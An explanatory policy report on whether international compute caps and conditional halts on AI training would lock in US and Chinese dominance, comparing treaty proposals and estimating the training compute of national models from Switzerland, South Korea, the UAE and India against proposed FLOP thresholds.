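# Sovereign AI programs as a hedge against compute caps that would fix the current ranking of states

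## Compute caps, national AI programs and the fear of a permanent second rank

A compute cap is a rule that forbids training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, or holding more than a set number of AI chips. A sovereign AI program is a state-backed effort to build or control national models, computing capacity and data. Researchers who fear catastrophic accidents or misuse proposed caps, while governments began national programs for security, industry and language. The two are now connected because a cap agreed in the next few years would take effect while companies in the United States and China, the two leading states, train nearly all the leading models. All other states, including South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, are non-leading, however much they spend. The worry is that a cap would keep the non-leading states in second place permanently, and that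 some of them are building models now to avoid this.

### Training compute

Developers train a modern AI model by passing a very large amount of data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second is a different measure, which describes the speed of a chip or data centre. A small cluster running for a year can do as much training as one twelve times its size running for a month, so limiting the compute used in a training run is different from limiting chips.

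A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of data, two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out the correction. A.X K1, a South Korean model from a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom, uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for any one token, and its developers assembled about 10 trillion tokens, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. One pass through that data takes 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴, operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

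Several American developers no longer publish the size of their models or their training data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains how Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large public database of models, estimates compute in such cases. Epoch works from the chips and how the developer used them or, failing that, from the model's benchmark scores. A treaty could hardly rest on such estimates, so it would need inspectors.

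*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that of the three technical inputs to AI, which are compute, data and algorithms, compute is the one governments can most easily control. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A government can keep a physical chip from a buyer, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a file of trained parameters. Officials can also count chips and operations. Very few firms make the hardware, and Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The paper also lists the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute, and the non-leading states' complaint is a specific form of that concern.

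Capping compute is still an imperfect way to limit AI capability, because better algorithms and data let a developer get more capability from the same amount of compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects progress to continue even under a cap below the amounts developers commonly use today. Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by restricting some AI research as well as training. Without such restrictions, a state with clever researchers and few chips could still improve its position.

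### A cap and a conditional halt

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out an early version of the idea. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) describes the technical and regulatory machinery, termed a "Compute Pause Button". The draft by Scher and colleagues at the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the most detailed. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training above one threshold, monitor it above a lower one, and ban large groups of chips outside monitored facilities.

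Under a conditional halt, by contrast, the parties may keep training but agree to stop or slow down if a stated danger sign or capability appears. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among international proposals still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. The two types can overlap. Ramiah and colleagues want to block training runs above a critical amount of compute, but also discuss which measurements might trigger a pause.

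When a state that is behind signs a compute cap, it can calculate how much room it has left to grow. A conditional halt starts at an unknown date, when a danger sign appears. The leading states may keep pulling ahead until then, and the halt would hold every country at the level it had reached. A state that expects to close the gap quickly might prefer to take that risk, but one that expects to fall further behind would do better with an early cap.

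How long the rule lasts matters as much as its form, because accepting a second rank until a known date is different from accepting it indefinitely. Finke examined how arms-control and environmental treaties end and found none that specifies when the whole treaty lapses because its purpose has been met. They mostly provide for a single state that wants to leave. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development and states could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

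### What counts as a sovereign AI program

Sovereign AI has no agreed definition. CNAS counts a project if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests and puts material public investment into domestic compute, models or data. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, describes sovereignty as a spectrum on which a country may control some layers of the technology but not others. It opens with a supercomputer planned for India, with Emirati money, American chips and Indian rules on where the data must stay.

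The CNAS index listed 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union by mid-2026, up from one project in January 2023, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Infrastructure (data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give researchers access to them) accounts for 59% of the projects, models for 32% and data for 9%. Two in five countries have only one project, so the phrase "sovereign AI program" can refer to a single modest computing centre as well as a national effort spanning infrastructure, models and data.

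Model projects differ in how much of the work a state does itself. The cheapest option is fine-tuning, in which a team downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and trains it further on local text so that it handles the national language, law or customs better. Meta's Llama is the base for 14 of the 25 projects that disclose one. Hardly any projects used Chinese base models before 2025, but projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan, now do.

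Other states train a model from scratch on imported chips. CNAS knew of 21 such projects in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. (Its August commentary puts them at about 40% of all model projects, but 21 of the roughly 63 in the index would be a third.) To train A.X K1, SK Telecom bought Nvidia H200 chips and ran up to 1,536 of them for about 73 days. Switzerland's Apertus is another example. According to CNAS, all of these models lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model beat one of Meta's models at the task.

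The most self-reliant program would train a model from scratch on domestic chips, and no country outside China is close to doing this. The A.X K1 consortium includes a Korean chip designer, Rebellions, but the model was trained on Nvidia hardware. CNAS finds it hard to envision any sovereign computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. Most programs therefore replace dependence on foreign cloud services with dependence on foreign chips.

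Any of these kinds of program can be a hedge, which a state spends money on now to limit its loss if a future it doesn't want comes about. Policy writers sometimes use the word more narrowly. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses "hedging" to mean drawing on AI from several countries, and lists it with three other strategies: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, and sharing sovereignty with other states.

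### Where the chips and the models are

The newest estimate of who has the computing power, dated 27 October 2026, is on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. It draws on a database that combines customs records with domestic chip production figures to track where AI chips have ended up since 2022. The more familiar claim, that the United States and China together hold 90% of computing power, is older. It is based on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), which added up the performance of large computing clusters by country; Epoch AI gives the result as of May 2025. For models, Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's list of "notable" releases as of 12 February 2026.

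| What is counted | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power by destination, 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of large AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each | Stanford HAI |

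The first two rows aren't good evidence that the rest of the world has nearly doubled its share, because one method follows chips across borders and the other adds up the big clusters that researchers could find. China's share is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip). Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview, new capacity doubles about every nine months, so any table of shares soon goes out of date.

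Chips located in one country can also belong to a company from another. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, is in the UAE, but Oracle operates it. Negotiators would have to settle whether a cap should count those chips as Emirati or American.

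The count of models also has limits. Epoch AI's staff choose the entries by hand for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or many citations, so a notable model is not necessarily a leading one. They credit a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there. The leading states are not level with each other either. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

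### The claim in four links

Writers on AI agreements often cite the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, it promises those members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

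Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes the treaty as a model, and proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict the most advanced AI chips for states that stay outside. An essay in an Indian publication, Founding Fuel's *India’s AI Gambit*, takes it as something to turn upside down. Behind both lies the thought that a cap could do to AI what the NPT did to nuclear weapons, and that states can see it coming. Spelled out, the claim has four links:

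1. A cap would fix the present ranking of states.
2. Non-leading states foresee this.
3. They build national models because of it.
4. The building makes a cap harder to agree.

Whether a cap fixes the ranking depends on how high it is and which countries it covers. Founding Fuel proposes a ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP for training, which it estimates is 100,000 times what India's language models used. Under that cap, India could keep advancing for years, and only the leaders would be constrained. A low cap would fix the ranking if it grandfathered existing models, letting the leading states keep systems that no one else may reproduce. An agreement that bound only the United States and China would not fix the ranking for long. Scher and colleagues expect that the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, so they want the halt to cover every country.

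The evidence so far suggests that governments pursue national AI programs for reasons other than anticipated compute caps. CNAS lists the drivers as security, economic gain, culture and autonomy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups them under national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power. Neither list has a heading for a future treaty. Governments demonstrably fear access denial, in which the state that controls the export of chips or models withdraws them without any treaty. CNAS wrote in February 2026 that many governments are hedging against the chance that Washington will change the rules or use their dependence as leverage. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that when the American government blocked access to Fable, an Anthropic model, the main reaction abroad was alarm at a "kill switch" in American hands.

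A domestic data centre protects a government much better against an export ban than against a compute cap. The two fears are easy to confuse because a government that expected either would start by building one. A model trained at home keeps working if a foreign supplier cuts off its service, but a cap would apply to that model's successor as it would to everyone else's.

National programs could make a cap harder to agree on. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit, and recommends that members be able to leave on four months' notice so that they have time to stay ahead of that country. Each new national program adds another country that might do this. Stanford FSI raises the opposite possibility, that once many countries have models that can do serious damage across borders, more of them may want common limits.

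Benefit sharing would give states that accept limits a share in AI access, computing power, income or decisions. Its advocates want terms good enough that a non-leading state may stop expecting permanent inferiority under a cap, or may see less need for its own model even if it still expects inferiority. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements to join. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* describes the task as balancing widespread access with non-proliferation. This is difficult because a more capable shared system is closer to what the cap was meant to keep from spreading.

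## How proposed caps and halts would divide states

A treaty could set the same training limit for every country and still leave two of them with the best models, most of the chips and the only votes. A cap or halt can fix four things in place: existing models, the stock of chips, the know-how for building better models, and the votes that decide later changes. Published proposals treat these so differently that a non-leading state could reasonably accept one and resist another.

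### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in every country and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would not need approval. The ban would start a little below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. They describe their thresholds as guesses that need further study.

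Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed at low precision perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the approval threshold but would find it impractical to break the ban.

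By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft lets people keep using these models, because many are open-weight and inspectors could not recall the copies. But it limits further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and could act only when both agreed. Under it, a technical body would run inspections and propose changes to the limits, which either country could veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site for any training run above 10²² FLOP and approve it in writing. A Japanese laboratory that stayed well under the ban would still have to open its code and data to inspection and get two foreign signatures, whereas an American laboratory would need one signature from its own government and one from China's.

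As under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, non-members would struggle to buy AI chips, because members would normally refuse to sell to them. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries through the cloud, although Scher and colleagues mention banning that too. If a non-member worked towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks), members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members could buy chips and use AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. A hypothetical sequence of steps towards the agreement includes a pool of resources that would spare countries the cost of "fully independent programs". This pool comes close to a substitute for sovereign AI, but it appears in only one bullet point of the draft.

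### Earlier caps, licences and pacing plans

The treaty Miotti published in 2023 has the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹, but it covers much more than training. It prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the ceiling. Companies would have to give up any larger models they already had, so on paper the leaders would lose their advantage in models. In practice, open-weight copies would remain, for the same reason that Scher and colleagues tolerate them.

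In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed national caps followed by a global moratorium. They wanted "the nations leading AI development" to go first, and named the United States and the United Kingdom. A treaty that gave council seats to the states on that list would have included the United Kingdom and left out China. Any list of leading states in an agreement depends on when the agreement is written.

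Several proposals would let a joint institution train models that no country or company may train alone. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a treaty by Tolga Bilge in which only a shared laboratory could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train a model, and nobody could use more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. In Miotti and Wasil's version, only the laboratory could go above 10²⁴. Under either plan, national programs, including those of the leading states, could no longer reach the frontier. A state's position would then depend on its share in the laboratory.

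Scholefield and her co-authors recommend a treaty that works more like a licence. Developers could train above a compute threshold if they passed audits of the model, their information security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development when the risks were unacceptable. Several non-leading states would take part, since Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the United Kingdom all had such institutes when the paper appeared. China had no official one, though five Chinese bodies together did similar work. The most thorough tests require access to a model's inner workings, however, and an institute may get that access only for models developed in its own country, so the other institutes would have to accept its results.

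The newest plans try to slow the leading companies without capping any training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies log how they use their computing power, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. Each company would then limit the share it spends on making models more capable. In one illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up their own development, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. One of their two candidates is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement.

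IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes pacing that would begin only if AI systems took over certain kinds of AI research beyond a stated threshold. Incentives would then push companies to move resources elsewhere, for example into spreading existing capabilities more widely. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with American companies and moving to international pacing as early as feasible. As long as only American companies slow down, everyone else gains ground on them, so the worry about being stuck permanently in the second rank arises only once pacing becomes international.

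| Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | What present holders keep | What non-leading states receive | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP, further training of older models above 10²³, unmonitored chips, some research | United States and China, by consensus | Existing models, and chips under monitoring | Chips and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | No fixed term; depends on progress in safety |
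| Miotti | Training, possession and use above 10²⁴ FLOP | A yearly conference of members, later an agency | Chips, but no model above the ceiling | A promise to work on sharing benefits | The agency may lift it once it can build such systems safely |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training above a threshold without passing audits | A network of AI safety institutes | Models, chips and the right to train after passing | A part in the audits, if they have an institute | A pause applies while risks are unacceptable |
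| Larsen and Dean | The share of a company's compute spent on more capable models | Companies report; an auditor checks | Models, chips and customers | Possibly better service as customers | A longer-lasting agreement takes over |

### A uniform cap and an exemption for incumbents

A cap that applies to everyone also stops the leaders' training, which is easy to overlook in complaints that a cap would lock in the present order. Suppose that a leader's best model took 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower's took 10²⁴, and that an agreement then sets the ceiling at 10²⁴. Without a ceiling, suppose the leader would quadruple its training compute each year, in line with the low end of a 2024 Epoch AI estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, and the follower would triple its own. After three years without the ceiling, the leader's best model would have taken about 240 times as much compute as the follower's.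 With the ceiling, the ratio would still be 100, assuming the leader kept its existing model.

| Rule | Leader's largest model (FLOP) | Follower's largest model (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | about 240 to 1 |
| Same cap for all, existing models stay | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 100 to 1 |
| Same cap for all, larger models given up | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 1 to 1 |
| Cap for followers, exemption for the leader | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ | 6,400 to 1 |

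A uniform cap that spares existing models freezes the leader's advantage at its present size. This follower would do better under it than with no cap, because the advantage would otherwise grow. A follower that could multiply its compute by ten every year would do better without a cap, because it would then catch the same leader in about five years. Exempting the leader would be far worse for both followers. The ratios measure compute, which is only a rough guide to capability, but the order of the four outcomes doesn't depend on the exact figures.

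A licence falls somewhere between a uniform rule and an exemption. The audits that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would not reserve large training runs for American or Chinese companies, but passing them would take money, specialist staff and a record of secure operation, and the present leaders have more of all three. If no one else could pass, the licence would work like an exemption for the leaders, and their lead could keep growing.

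Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of its chips that a company can devote to more capable models. Under a 15% limit, a company with a million chips could devote 150,000 to such models, and a company with 10,000 chips could devote 1,500. The ratio between them stays at 100 to 1, and the larger company can raise its allowance by buying more chips. A worldwide limit of this kind would protect the present ranking better than a fixed ceiling in FLOP. It would also leave companies more computing power for customers, which could make it harder for national providers to win those customers at home.

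A uniform cap would also freeze a smaller advantage than a comparison of the largest models suggests. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, anyone could download an open-weight model from before the agreement and train it further, up to 10²³ FLOP. The leaders' advantage would therefore be the gap between their best private models and the best open ones. That gap could still grow a little, because the draft's definition of restricted training methods excludes techniques such as better prompting, which improve a model's performance without changing its parameters.

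The date of the agreement could matter more than any of this. Scher and colleagues warn that if a halt came after someone had trained a model able to do much of AI research itself, limits on training would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also need to control how its owner ran it. A non-leading state that signed a late halt without such controls would be accepting that a rival could permanently use such a model for AI research.

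### Know-how

Better algorithms would gradually erode any lead in models that a cap froze in place. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a new model trained at the cap would match an old one trained with 100 times as much compute. Other countries could then match the leader's old model, and every country would be training under the same cap.

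The draft's ban on research would prevent this. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different version of the text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the research such a ban would restrict. The list includes better methods for training leading models, ways of training across scattered or consumer computers, alternatives to machine learning, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. An agency would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and no member could fund, teach or publish banned research.

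The people who already have this knowledge are concentrated in the leading states. To estimate the number of researchers that inspectors would have to follow, Scher and colleagues counted the contributors named in the reports on six families of models, all from American or Chinese companies, and found 2,708. Under the ban these people would keep what they know, including whatever their employers never published, while a university in Seoul or Paris could not lawfully work it out. The draft would also require every report on a training run above 10²² FLOP to include the code, and the technical body would pass all its information to the two leading states, the United States and China, which would then see how each national program trained its models.

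The drafters have a serious reason for the ban. If algorithms kept improving at the present rate, the smallest cluster that inspectors had to watch would shrink by two-thirds each year, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. An agency could instead keep lowering the ceiling, as is expected under Miotti's treaty, but this would preserve the ranking just as much. If the ceiling fell by two-thirds each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, new models would never catch up with the old ones that their owners had kept. Miotti's treaty avoids this problem because it lets nobody keep those models.

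### Chips and chip factories

Scher and colleagues would leave chips with their owners, who could run existing models on them under supervision. Large data centres could stay where they are. Members could also buy more chips, and these purchases would normally be approved, so a non-leading state wouldn't have to stay at its present level. However, the council could restrict world production to the replacement of old chips and a "modest expansion". If it did, and each owner mostly replaced its own old chips, the United States would keep about its present 72% of AI computing power.

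The rule for chip-making equipment is much stricter. Every council member would have to agree to a sale, after weighing the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or later leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that a chip is useful for a few years, whereas a factory can supply chips for many. They worry about a country that joins, builds an industry with other members' help, and then withdraws. A country that wanted to make its own AI chips with imported machines would therefore need permission from both leading states. This clause could do more than the training limit to prevent a fully independent program.

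A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over to a custodian the council approved. After that, it would still risk attack if others had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. The clause also applies to the United States and China, but it is hard to imagine either of them handing over its data centres or being forced to. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly because breaking an agreement would damage their reputation.

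Scher and colleagues mention other ways to discourage withdrawal that they left out of their text. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. The parties could also place key infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Non-leading states would much prefer the third-country arrangement because it would give a few of them leverage over the leaders.

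### Who has a vote

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for a council of two. No agreement could work without the United States and China, and each will want to be sure that nobody can overrule it on security. Two members can also change the rules faster than a large conference can. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could alter the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The limits are also harder to relax under short-term pressure because both members must agree.

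The objection is that the other members would be bound by rules they could not change. An amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it. Other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to adopt their recommendations. The technical body could also permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes its head considered safe, as long as neither council member objected. Examples include medical research and self-driving cars, but other purposes could also qualify. The United States and China could therefore exempt themselves from a uniform cap without asking any other member. Inspections on suspicion would also need both countries' votes, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

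A government may still judge this better than an uncontrolled race. But Finke argues that a state that gives up too much of its freedom to decide is more likely to break an agreement, particularly because its view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. The council's design and the terms of withdrawal make each other harder to accept, because a member that disliked a new rule could neither vote against it nor leave with its computing capacity intact.

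The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version combines the same training limits with a much wider vote. Its 15-member council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by all parties from across the world's regions. Most decisions, including those on inspections, would need a simple majority, so the ten elected members together could outvote the permanent five. Every party would also have one vote in a conference that sets overall policy and the budget. A developer asking to train between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could go ahead if the agency hadn't replied or asked for more time within 30 days. The agency would keep what it learned about the run confidential unless it found a violation.

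This version has its own weakness. The council could adjust the training limits by majority vote, but deeper changes would require an amendment, which any party could block by voting against it. Washington and Beijing might also refuse to join a body that could outvote them. Scher and colleagues accept that powerful states will sign only what suits their security and economic interests. That assumption is realistic, but it is a better reason to give the two leaders strong protection than to deny everyone else a vote.

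Scher and colleagues expect that the council of two may also admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The clearest source of such leverage is the chip supply chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and South Korea has two of the main producers of the fast memory in AI chips. Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC, but its disputed status would probably keep it off the council. The draft suggests a separate arrangement for Taiwan, like the one that lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants. A state that wants a seat might therefore do better to invest in a part of the supply chain that others can't replace than in a national model. The United States and China would still both have to agree, and they would have reason to hesitate because the consensus rule would give each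 new member a veto.

### How the limit would end

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as necessary, potentially for decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it, including years of success in alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Another condition is a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. If the halt ended with such a project, a non-leading state's position would depend on whether it was included.

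Finke pictures the limit ending in steps, each raising the amount of compute a developer may use. He suggests that members could appoint experts to judge when a step is safe, but notes that governments may disagree with the experts about which risks matter most. A fixed term that members can vote to extend is easier to verify, but developers who expect the limit to expire can use the last months to prepare for larger training runs.

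If a cap were raised, the states with the most chips and the most experienced researchers would be the first to use the higher limit. A cap could stop the leaders from advancing for ten years, and the old ranking could still return within months of its end unless chips and know-how had spread in the meantime. A non-leading state therefore has as much reason to bargain over what it may build and learn during a halt as over when the halt ends.

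## National models measured against the caps

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have forbidden models that Switzerland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have already trained. India has come close to that limit. Many national programs publish the size of their models and training datasets, so anyone can roughly estimate the compute used and see which states a given cap would stop.

### Estimating compute from a developer's report

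The estimate applies the rule of six operations per parameter per token to a whole training run:

C ≈ 6ND

Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times a 10²⁴ cap. The *Apertus* paper (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7% higher.

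Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but pass each token through only a few of them. For these models, N has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. The South Korean model A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters but only 33 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate its compute by a factor of about 21.

Near a threshold, the choice of what to count can decide whether a model is allowed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes six models, one of which has 6.9 billion parameters in its main network and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens before its final tuning. Those figures give an estimate of 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under a 10²⁴ cap. Including the layer that turns the network's output into words raises the estimate to 1.1 ×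 10²⁴. Both estimates leave out discarded training. When training became unstable, the engineers sometimes returned to an earlier saved copy, and the longest of these rollbacks discarded about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Adding that amount to the lower estimate would also put the model over the cap.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a problem and learns from how they score, requires a different compute calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for writing each token, two for running it through a reference copy of the model, and six for the training step. The total is ten operations per parameter for every token the model writes, rather than six.

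The amount of text in each token also varies. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another model with a strong Korean component, the text that the developers' tokenizer splits into 12.5 trillion tokens would make more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers they compared. A model of a given size therefore needs at least a sixth less compute to process the same text with their tokenizer.

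Inspectors with access to the hardware could also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that peak the run achieved. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for an Italian model built by a private firm, Engineering Group, and reports 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, while 6ND gives 4.5 × 10²². Part of the gap comes from rounding, since the model's "3 billion" active parameters are closer to 3.2 billion. An error of this size matters only for a model near a threshold.

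### Eight models from four countries

SK Telecom built A.X K2 for the Korean government's sovereign AI project. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model, and the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) covers its predecessor. Another Korean developer, Upstage, presents its model as sovereign AI in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). The Indian company Sarvam AI trained two models on computing power from the government's IndiaAI mission. *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* gives their token counts, and *Sarvam-105B* gives the larger model's active parameters.

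| Model | Country | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND estimate (FLOP) | Multiple of a 10²⁴ cap | Possible growth before 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 | 1.6 times |
| K2-Horizon 32B | UAE | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 | 2.2 times |
| K2-Horizon 375B | UAE | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 | 4.2 times |
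| A.X K1 | South Korea | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 | 5 times |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 | 5.9 times |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 9.0 × 10²³ | 0.9 | 11 times |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ | 0.74 | 13 times |
| Sarvam-30B | India | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ | 0.23 | 43 times |

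Solar Open 2 is too close to 10²⁴ to tell from the formula which side it falls on. The French company Mistral did not publish a token count when it released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, so the model's compute is unknown. But with 41 billion active parameters, it would have crossed 10²⁴ after about 4 trillion tokens. Every model in the table was trained on more than twice that many, so Mistral Large 3 is very probably above 10²⁴.

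A model's place in the table is a weak indicator of its quality. Apertus took the most compute partly because it uses all 70 billion parameters on every token. The UAE's flagship has more than five times as many parameters in total but took well under half the compute.

Switzerland would also run into the limit of 10²³ FLOP that the draft by Scher and colleagues sets on further training of existing models. In 2026 the Swiss team added images, audio and a longer memory for text to Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took about 2 trillion more tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than eight times the limit, which would have allowed about 240 billion tokens. Even the upgrade of the 8-billion-parameter model, with 4 trillion extra tokens, took almost twice the limit. Under such a rule a state could keep its national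 model but not upgrade it in this way.

### How quickly the chips could reach each line

India's government counts about 38,000 AI chips in the shared pool it subsidises through the IndiaAI mission. If all of them were H100s running at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, together they would perform 1.52 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 hours and 10²⁶ in about 76 days. The next table compares this with a cluster of 4,096 chips, the most the Swiss team used for Apertus.

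| Line (FLOP) | National models in the first table above it | 4,096 chips at 40% | 38,000 chips at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | All eight | 1.7 hours | 11 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Five, with Solar Open 2 uncertain | 7 days | 18 hours |
| 10²⁵ | None | 71 days | 8 days |
| 10²⁶ | None | almost 2 years | 76 days |

India's real pool is much less powerful than this imaginary one. It mixes H100s and newer Nvidia chips with weaker or older ones and with other makers' products. Several private cloud companies own the chips and rent them to many users, so nobody could easily join them into one cluster. By the 6ND estimate, training Sarvam AI's two models took about 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP in total, which the imaginary pool could do in less than 18 hours. The computing power a developer can get at one time and in one place matters more than the national total.

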